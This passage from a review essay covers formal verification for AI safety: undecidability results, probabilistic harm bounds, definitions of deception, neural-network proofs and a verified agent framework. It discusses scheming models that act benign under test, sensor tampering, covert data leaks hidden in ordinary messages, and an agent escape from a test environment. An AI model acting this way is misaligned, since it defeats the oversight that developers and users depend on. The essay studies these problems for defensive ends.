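Three papers from 2026 try to take the argument further. In the latest, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026), Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The theorem has three assumptions. The programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rules judge only a program's visible behaviour. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

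Pérez-Acle then asks whether certificates could cover every program that breaks a rule, and every program that keeps it:

| Rule | Every violation? | Every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The number of steps a program takes to reach a forbidden operation can serve as a certificate that it performs the operation, since anyone can run the program that far and check. But running it for a thousand steps without seeing the operation doesn't show that the next step is safe. Leaks are harder to confirm, because if the program has published a line when run with one secret and nothing when run with another, the second run may just be slow and publish the same line later.

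Every rulebook of this kind also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden operation, so a sound rulebook never certifies it. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe.

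A bigger rulebook could include this program, since we have just shown that it is safe if the first rulebook is sound. The bigger rulebook would then miss a different safe program. So every rulebook misses some safe program, even though each safe program is in some rulebook. Some safe programs are still too hard to certify in practice. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying it would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem.

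Real computers have finite memory, so all these questions are decidable in principle, but deciding them can take impractically long. Suppose programs may run for at most T steps. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that is always right must spend about T steps on it. In the worst case, reading the code in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox. A program with m bits of memory can take about 2^m steps before it repeats a state, and the checker's worst-case running time grows accordingly.

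To measure how often this matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random programs therefore rarely cause this problem, but a deceptive agent that knew how the gatekeeper worked could deliberately write programs that do.

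The theorem covers all programs in a universal language, and all rulebooks. It applies most directly to cyberoffense and to deceptive agents that write code, because a forbidden system call or a published password is a visible event. Pérez-Acle describes the forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm", so the theorem adds little about bioweapon uplift, persuasion or gradual disempowerment, where the difficulty is defining the harm at all.

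### Finite machines and self-modification

In June, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argued that neither finite hardware nor repeated checks would solve the problem. An alignment property here is any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The argument has four cases:

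| What one verifier must handle | Result |
|---|---|
| Every program, over unlimited inputs | Undecidable, by Rice's theorem |
| Every specification, on all finite machines | Undecidable, by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot |
| Every specification, on one fixed finite machine | Decidable, but intractable in the worst case |
| Every self-modifying program, one rewrite ahead | Undecidable, by Rice's theorem again |

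In the third case, a verifier could search through every possibility, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Gumbau Mezquita compares it to chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions, more than any computer could ever search.

In the second case, no algorithm can settle every specification across all finite machines, but a single specification may still have a proof that covers all of them. The water tank's proof, for example, covers every rim height and every interval between turns.

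The fourth case assumes that the result of a rewrite depends only on what the program computes. It also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe after a rewrite, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe when rewritten. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next rewrite will change its safety status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this doesn't follow. If every rewrite produces a program that never answers, all the assumptions hold, yet anyone who knows that the present system is safe also knows that the next one will not be. A system can also stay safe while it keeps changing. The water tank's controller could rewrite itself every second without causing an overflow if something else enforced the flow limit. Gumbau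 Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted rewrites can take a system outside the theorem, though it makes the system somewhat less able to improve itself.

Another of the June results concerns deceptive agents. If a verifier approves every system that behaves well on a finite set of test inputs, some system will pass and then behave badly on other inputs. A self-modifying system could do this at every stage, even if the test set kept growing. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to verifiers that read the code, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

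Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervised, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be far simpler than the system the proofs are about.

These theorems apply to any harm that depends only on one program's inputs and outputs. The main such threat is a deceptive agent that changes its behavior after its developers have approved it. The theorems do not apply to gradual disempowerment, because many systems could cause it together without any one of them misbehaving.

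### Outputs too complex to certify

The April result concerns single outputs. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes one interaction (the input, the output and the policy that governs them) as a string of bits, x. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

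Hasan assumes one fixed theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. He also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of the strings of that length comply with the policy. He then shows that, once n is large enough, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

Suppose a theory could prove, for some large n, that a particular string x has no program shorter than n bits. A short program could then search the theory's proofs until it found such a statement, and print the x in it. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n, and writing a million in binary takes just 20 bits. The program would therefore be shorter than n bits and yet print a string that supposedly has no program that short, which is a contradiction.

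Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. But the theorem rules out only proving both that an interaction complies and that its complexity is above that level. For example, a policy might require the output to be an even number. A random even number with a million digits is very complex, but its last digit is enough to prove that it complies, without any proof that it is complex.

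Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output. This is sensible, but a fixed checker would have to check those proofs, so if the inference were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach. For bioweapon uplift and persuasion, where the harm may come from a single answer or message, writing the policy is a harder problem than this limit on verification.

### Programs designed to be proved

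The standard reply to all these theorems is that they rule out a single verifier for all programs, but not a proof about one program designed for verification. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes this point about Rice's theorem in response to Alfonseca and colleagues. Fox adds that the theorem covers only what a machine computes, not traits such as its running time or number of states. This second point helps less with safety, because harm mostly depends on what a system does.

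Developers who can't prove that a program is safe can change it until they can. Perhaps nobody will ever know whether the earlier program, which runs T and then performs the forbidden action, is safe. But if its author deletes the forbidden action, the proof is trivial.

With the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro want, whoever supplies a program has to find the proof that it is safe, and a program without a proof doesn't run, even if it is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The eBPF verifier, which decides what extra code may run inside the core of the Linux operating system, works this way.

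A verifier that admits only programs it can prove safe will also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that admitted a small finite model only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but it accepted only 72 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47 per cent of those with five. A better rule would accept more. Similarly, an AI agent that needs a proof of safety before acting can't take a safe action if the proof is too hard to find.

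In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop the reply for neural networks. They would start with a few components already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, which gives infinitely many provably safe systems. They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication.

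If the network's input has L bits, a verifier could in principle check all 2^L inputs, but this is infeasible for all but the smallest inputs. Melo and colleagues instead propose a filter. A judge function checks each input and output, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default. The proof is short, since the system can return only an output the judge approved or the default. The filter works only if the network halts, because otherwise the judge has no output to examine.

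Agents are a problem here because they call a model in a loop that may never end. The judge also approves outputs one at a time, so a series of approved outputs could still do harm together. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and also an objective in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much more convincing, because the objective stops the system only if the system actually pursues it, which is the sort of thing the verifier was supposed to establish.

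Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that halting doesn't give a guarantee across all finite machines, but developers need one only for the machines they use. Alfonseca and colleagues raise the stronger objection that a superintelligence has to be able to run any program, so restricted classes of programs are no use. However, a system can be universal and still have provable limits. An interpreter with no instruction for using the network can run any computation, but no computation it runs can send an email. The impossibility proof assumes that the harmful operation is available. Whether engineers can make it unavailable in a real system depends on effect exclusivity, which computability theory doesn't settle.

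A more serious weakness of the reply, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody still has to write the judge function. For the tank, this function is a single comparison, but nobody has written a judge function that detects manipulation.

### A bound on harm without a known model

A weaker option for a verifier is to bound the probability of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound that doesn't require knowing which model of the world is right. They imagine a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee always goes by its most pessimistic member, it will never underestimate the danger.

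In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues ignore the least plausible ones. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls as data come in. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. Then choose a cutoff α smaller than δp. Rank the theories by their current probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

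true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The proof rests on an earlier result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δp as data arrive. Combined probabilities never exceed 1, so the minimum probability a theory needs to stay under consideration is at most α. Since α is less than δp, the true theory always stays under consideration when this bound holds, and the most pessimistic estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. A guardrail can then block any action whose estimate is above some limit.

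Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten levers. The rewards depended on ten hidden bits, which gave 1,024 equally likely theories. A reward above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. A 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a simple average over the theories, but the theorem provides no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024.

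The risk limit for each action also has to be strict. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent, because 25 actions at that level of risk would cause an explosion about 93 per cent of the time.

The bound assumes that harm is a formally defined event that either happens or doesn't, and that every theory assigns it a probability. Developers don't have to write the rule for harm by hand, but they do need a source of data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work. The true theory must also be among the hypotheses and have a prior probability above zero. In the game, the true theory was included by design. In biology, a theory could fit nearly all the laboratory data and still be wrong about one new pathogen, and if every hypothesis shared that error, the bound could be too low.

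Deceptive agents raise a further problem because the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that the sensors have *recorded* harm make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensors. No amount of earlier data can separate them. A small enough α is likely to keep both theories under consideration, and if the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt. But in practice a neural network would have to estimate all these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors.

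## Deceptive agents in formal definitions and small-network proofs

Bengio and colleagues' bound works only if harm is a formally defined event. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) defines deception mathematically, even though whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the speaker believed and wanted. The definition works well in small games, but proving that a large neural network never deceives anyone is much harder.

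### Belief, intention and deception

Ward and colleagues use structural causal games, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include chance events, agents' decisions and agents' payoffs. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing. Fixing every agent's policy and every chance event determines all the other values, so we can also work out what would have happened if one of those values had been different.

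The definitions all depend on such what-if questions. Roughly:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would have acted on seeing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false.
- An agent intends to cause an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, some alternative policy would have paid at least as well as the one it chose.
- A signaller deceives a target about a statement if the signaller intends to cause the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

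In a game based on theirs, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength, and either defends its position or retreats. An enemy sees what the army does, but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which is to defend if it is strong and retreat if it is weak.

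Suppose the enemy attacks only when the army retreats. The army's average scores are then:

| Army's policy | Enemy attacks if the army retreats | Enemy certain to stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Bluffing therefore pays. The enemy can't do better either, because an army that always defends is still strong nine times out of ten.

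A weak army that defends is deceiving the enemy about being strong, because it meets all the conditions for deception. The enemy stays away, as it would if it saw that the army was strong, and would attack if it saw that the army was weak, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. The army doesn't count as believing this, because it defends whatever its strength. It is defending in order to keep the enemy away, because the honest policy would score higher than always defending (3.0 against 2.9) if the enemy were certain to stay away.

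Now suppose that defending earns the extra point even for a weak army. The army still always defends, and the enemy still wrongly stays away. But the army would defend even if the enemy were certain to stay away, so it isn't defending to influence the enemy, and this is not deception. Someone who only watched what happened in the two cases could not tell which one involved deception.

Ward and colleagues also derive a test that needs only the diagram. If no chain of arrows runs from the signaller's decision, through the target's decision, to the signaller's payoff, the signaller has nothing to gain from influencing the target and can't deceive it in this sense. In their experiments, training agents on objectives without such chains reduced deception. A chatbot trained on human ratings has this kind of chain, because its answer affects the rater's decision, which affects the chatbot's reward.

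### What a proof would need

To prove that a real AI system never deceives anyone, we would need its diagram, including its payoffs. Nobody writes down a language model's payoffs as a game designer would, and we can't safely use the training objective instead, because a network may learn to pursue something else that earned the same rewards in training. The diagram must also show how listeners decide, which again raises the problem of modelling people.

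We would also need to know what the system believes. Because the definition refers to behaviour, researchers can test this by showing the system evidence for or against a statement and seeing whether its actions change. But each experiment covers one statement in one situation, and the system may act differently if it recognises the experiment.

Finally, the proof would have to cover every input the system might receive in use. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier treating the model as a black box may have to try all of them, because any prompt it skips could be the exception. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs whose structure a formal rule can describe. That might suit a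 system that reads standard forms, but not a chatbot whose users can type anything.

### Behaving well only in tests

The definition above concerns one decision, but many safety researchers worry more about a lasting policy. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, describes scheming models as ones that knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals while hiding their true capabilities and intentions. Hobbhahn's company, Apollo Research (2026), warns that a model that can recognise tests and deceive may appear benign in them and act differently once deployed. Such a model could do every task honestly and well during testing, and an examiner who checked each statement would find nothing wrong.

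This policy is easy to describe formally. The system should do the same thing with a given task whether or not there are signs of a test. Like Pérez-Acle's rule about two secrets, this property compares two runs of the same program. Listing the signs is difficult. Examples from the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) include files with names like "grader.py", which models searched for while being tested. Others might be an oddly tidy story or a bank account with a round balance.

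Some models have become much more likely to suspect a test. In the same talk, Hobbhahn gave rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. Apollo later doubted its own tests of Claude 4.6, which suggests that the problem has grown.

A careful, honest model might also notice that a scenario looks artificial, so suspecting a test doesn't show that a model would misbehave outside one. But it does weaken the evidence from the test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent. This limit assumes that those 40 tests resemble real use and that the testers detected every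 case in which the model was suspicious.

Some evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they strengthened it. Ordinary test results may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

One response is to make tests more realistic, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a tool that simulates deployment settings. Another is to monitor agents during real use, typically with a second AI agent that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor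 agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Better tests can't solve the whole problem, because cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of hidden behaviour.

### Proofs about the network itself

A proof about the network's weights would avoid this problem because it would also cover untested inputs. Researchers have competed at such proofs every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. Within a time limit, a tool must either prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find an input that breaks it.

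The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so AI already helps build verifiers as well as find proofs.

These are real achievements, but the networks are small or have few inputs. Three tools solved all 186 problems about networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Those networks have 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and some of the problems took days to solve when researchers first posed them. The best tools also solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but these too had only five inputs. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the best result was 160 of 200 problems solved. On a set chosen to include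 especially hard cases, it was 38 of 60, even though the networks had been trained to make proofs easier.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The properties are also much narrower than honesty. A typical one is that a classifier gives a particular photograph the same label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. This is called local robustness because it concerns only inputs close to one example.

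One set of problems does concern honesty. The European Union requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask, so a chatbot needs to recognise the question. The researchers took many such questions, rephrased each in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box that contains all its versions. A tool has to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as the same kind of question.

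The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. If a user's wording of "Am I talking to a person?" falls outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply. Even if the classifier recognises the question, something else must make the chatbot answer truthfully.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from one early-stage tool, 94 from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. A guarantee therefore depends on the verifier being correct, unless the verifier produces a proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

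### Why the bounds become too loose

Verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. They never prove a false property, but they fail to prove some true ones.

Interval arithmetic shows why. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. To subtract one range from another, we take the lowest possible result and the highest:

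[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Let f(x) = x − x for x between 0 and 1, so f(x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. This range is a sound over-approximation, but it is too loose to prove even that f(x) is less than 0.5.

The errors can grow with every layer of a network. Suppose x and y are each between −1 and 1. One layer computes x + y and x − y. The next takes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives back x and y exactly. Interval arithmetic puts the results of both layers in [−2, 2]. The true range after two layers is still [−1, 1], so the bound is twice as wide as it should be. After 20 of these alternating layers, the bound is [−1,024, 1,024], although the true range is unchanged.

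We can shrink the error by splitting the inputs. If we bound x − x separately for x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, the result falls to [−0.5, 0.5]. Ten pieces give [−0.1, 0.1]. But splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, and for 3,072 inputs the number of boxes has 3,073 digits. The best tools track how quantities depend on each other, so they compute x − x as 0, and then split only the cases that still matter. This works very well for simple arithmetic, but networks also contain curved functions and switches that the tools can only approximate, and the approximation errors still add up.

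Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a more careful method of this kind to attention heads in small language models. Attention heads are the parts of a network that determine which words it draws on. An earlier study had concluded that two heads in GPT-2 did the same job, spotting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues made tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word in 60 sentences. They could prove that one head kept its main focus under these changes in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

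No one could learn this much by watching the heads on single inputs. But the largest changes they studied were about 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word. For results that span several layers, they used an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, instead of a fully proved bound. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1 per cent of cases, although up to 90.9 per cent might be true, judging by a search for counterexamples. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

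### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Local robustness can't show that a model behaves well on inputs unlike those the testers chose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a result that covers every input. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list of four, each between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible lists.

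Running a model on every list would prove this, but it takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model. Gross and colleagues instead worked out how the models solved the task. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the model copies it to the output.

This makes shorter proofs possible. On the list 5, 9, 40, 12, for example, the model's output is roughly a blend of its outputs on simpler lists. Each simpler list keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 12, and fills the other places with copies of 40, 12 or just one of the remaining numbers. If the model gets all those lists right, it must also get the original right. The proof therefore has to check only the simpler lists, and one simpler list can cover many originals.

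| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| A cruder short proof | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

Checking only the simpler lists reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The last row shows how quickly a bound can become useless. In the shortest proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the network with simple approximations. Each was accurate, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. As in interval arithmetic, the worst case was far larger than the real error, and nobody could explain why the errors didn't accumulate in practice.

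Even the 95.31 per cent bound would be too weak to rule out deception. The model could still be wrong on almost 800,000 lists, while a deceptive agent may need to misbehave on only one. Proofs about average accuracy are much better suited to a model that makes random mistakes than to one that chooses when to misbehave.

Later work extended the method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock, and found that one part of the network was approximately computing an integral. That explanation makes it possible to bound this part's behaviour without running it on every input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers also obtained useful bounds for networks that learned more general algebraic operations, and that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. It identifies writing the proofs by hand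 as the main obstacle to larger models. AI may well remove that obstacle, but the errors would still accumulate, and honesty in conversation, unlike these tasks, has no right answer that a short formula can state.

### Leaving the weights out of the proof

GSAI advocates can accept nearly all of this. As Ammann replied to Hatfield-Dodds, the approach doesn't depend on proving anything about a large model's weights. Its proofs are about the actions a system can take, so they can limit a deceptive agent just as they can an honest one.

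This is a good reply when the harm is an action that a program can recognise. Suppose a company's AI agent may pay out at most £1,000 a day, and a separate program blocks anything above that. Nobody needs to know what the agent believes, whether it suspects a test or how its layers work. It is much easier to prove that the agent can't overspend than to prove that it is honest.

But the reply doesn't cover harm that comes from what an agent tells people. If the rule allows larger payments with a manager's approval, the agent could deceive the manager into approving one. The program would then let the payment through, and the agent would have complied with the specification.

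## Machine-checked prototypes that limit an agent's actions

A cap on payments limits what an agent can do, so it works whatever the agent believes or wants. Moon and Varshney extend this idea to other kinds of action and support it with a computer-checked proof. Engineers have long built fail-safes on the same principle. A reactor's control rods drop under gravity if active control fails, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever the cause.

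The prototype shows that such proofs are feasible for a very small piece of software. It is harder to establish effect exclusivity, the assumption that an agent can affect the outside world only through the interface in the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment by a route its designers had not allowed for.

### An AI that might do anything

A language model by itself only produces text. An agentic framework is the ordinary software that turns this text into actions, such as opening a file or calling another program, and passes the results back to the model. Moon and Varshney verify the framework, not the model.

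These prototypes require every action to have a type, which defines the kinds of action that exist and the details each contains. An action for reading a file, for instance, would contain the file's location. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that can return any action of that type at any moment, which verification researchers call havoc. If the framework follows the rules for every action the AI could return, it follows them whether the AI is honest, deceptive or choosing actions at random.

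This avoids most of the difficulties with proofs about deception. The impossibility theorems are no obstacle either, since the proof concerns only one framework. But the proof relies on a parser, the code that converts the model's raw text into a typed action.

### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

The method handles boundary-enforceable properties, which a program can check without interpreting what any words mean. Moon and Varshney write such a property as Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before a step, a is the AI's action, e is the event that reaches the outside world and s′ is the state afterwards.

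In the example of the company that lets its agent pay out at most £1,000 a day, the state s records how much the agent has already paid that day. If e is a payment of x pounds, the rule requires that the amount in s plus x is at most 1,000, and that s′ records the new total. If the agent tried to pay out £5,000 in one day through payments of £100, the framework would refuse the eleventh. A rule can therefore cover a series of actions, as long as the state records the information the rule depends on.

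Content-level properties depend on what an output means or does to its reader. If the agent tells a manager that a supplier has delivered the goods, nothing in the action or the state of the software shows whether that is true. The table below shows where Moon and Varshney draw the line. Its last column gives examples of what a program might check.

| Harm | Within the method's scope? | Possible check |
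|---|---|---|
| Sending model weights or private data to unapproved destinations | Yes | Is the destination on the approved list? |
| Unauthorised network access | Yes | Does the action open a connection that the rules don't allow? |
| Irreversible payments | Yes | Are the recipient, the amount and the running total within limits? |
| Destroying files or changing databases | Yes | Is this item one that the agent may change? |
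| Tampering with monitoring or training systems | Yes | Does the action touch a protected system? |
| Untruthful statements | No | – |
| Deception | No | – |
| Manipulation | No | – |

The rows marked "yes" include many of the worst things a deceptive agent could do, and much of what an agent would do in a cyberattack. But a rule that checks only where a message is sent can miss leaks in its contents. An agent allowed to email customers could hide a password in an ordinary-looking message to one of them, so a full rule against leaks would also have to limit how much information the agent's messages can convey.

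Security specialists also want this kind of control. *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance. They ranked formal verification of security properties ninth, with unauthorised exfiltration (secretly sending data out) as the example. One co-author helped found a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market.

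### How the theorem works

Suppose an agent may read only files in the folder /work/agent. The proof uses an abstract model of the framework, which briefly describes what may happen, and a concrete model, which follows the program in much more detail, including which part of a task is running and what history the program keeps.

Each model is a transition system with a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions the AI can return, and a set of boundary events, which are the effects on the outside world. It also specifies which combinations of event and new state can follow from each state and action. At least one combination must always be possible, so neither model can get stuck. When the framework refuses an action, the event is that nothing happens in the outside world.

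A short run might look like this:

| AI's action | Concrete model | Abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Empty history, first part of the task | No files read |
| Read /work/agent/report.txt | Checks the folder, reads the file, adds it to the history | A permitted read |
| Read /home/anna/diary.txt | Checks the folder, refuses, carries on | No effect |

The concrete model *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

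1. The two starting states match.
2. If the two models are in matching states and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the new states match too.
3. If two steps match and the abstract step obeys the abstract rule, the concrete step obeys the concrete rule.

The theorem also assumes that the abstract model satisfies its rule at every step, whatever actions the AI returns. Under these assumptions, the concrete model satisfies its own rule at every step, again whatever the AI returns.

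The proof is by induction, like the one for the water tank. For any run of the concrete model, the starting states match by condition 1. By condition 2, the abstract model can copy the first concrete step and end in a matching state, so it can copy the next step, and so on. This gives a complete abstract run with the same actions. Every step of that run obeys the abstract rule by assumption, so every step of the concrete run obeys the concrete rule by condition 3.

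Every step the program can take must match a step in the abstract model, but the abstract model may also allow steps the program never takes. This makes it a sound over-approximation of the program. If a programmer forgot to check the folder, the concrete model would include a step that reads Anna's diary, and the abstract model would have no matching step. Condition 2 would fail, and the proof checker would reject the proof.

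The theorem covers only events in a model. To extend it to a real computer, Moon and Varshney need effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect the agent can cause has a matching event in the model. The concrete model also leaves out timing, hardware and programs that run at the same time, much as the proofs about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, exclude hardware faults.

The rule may also differ from what people intended. The prototype's formal rule requires the location of every recorded read to *start with* the location of the workspace. If the software compared these locations as plain text, it would also accept /work/agent-old/diary.txt, which is in a different folder. Programmers can prevent this by comparing folder names one at a time, but they could not learn from the proof that they needed to.

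### The PocketFlow prototype

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny also translated the verified code into runnable Python.

The prototype has four types of action and three rules. The agent may read only files in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. When Moon and Varshney gave the running program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

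These rules cover much less than the list of harms above. None of them directly limits payments or network connections. The rule on tools checks only whether a tool is on the list of allowed tools, so if that list included a payment tool, someone would have to write and prove another rule to limit amounts. Moon and Varshney have shown that the method works, but they haven't yet shown that it can stop most of the harms they place within its scope.

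Moon and Varshney had AI do much of the formal work. In their seven-phase pipeline, one Claude model explored the code and a more capable one wrote the specifications and repaired failed proofs. The pipeline is a direct attempt to remove the specification bottleneck that Dickson worried about.

An AI that can see a program may write a specification that only describes what the program already does. For example, if a faulty program could read any file, the specification might say that the agent may read any file, and the proof would succeed despite the fault. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney use what they call an information barrier, which gives the step that writes the safety rule a description of the interface and a template for the rule, but not the program.

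Each specification then has to pass three quality gates:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the specification and check its types within thirty seconds.
- **Vacuity.** When the pipeline strips the proof of its main content, the proof must fail.
- **Discrimination.** When an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, the proof must fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, with and without the barrier. One workflow was an agent that reads files, and the other was an agent that looks up documents before answering a question. Every path through both workflows passed the gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. The runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more than those with it because the AI also had to read the program.

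For software this small, checking a proof takes almost no time, and most of the work goes into writing the specification. It is still unclear whether the method scales. Moon and Varshney want to try it on LangChain, a much larger framework, and say the engineering test is an interface with dozens of action types.

### A proof about an empty list

One specification passed every gate but protected nothing. The document agent was allowed to open only documents on an approved list, but the template listed the tools the agent had called and the approved tools, and had no entry for documents.

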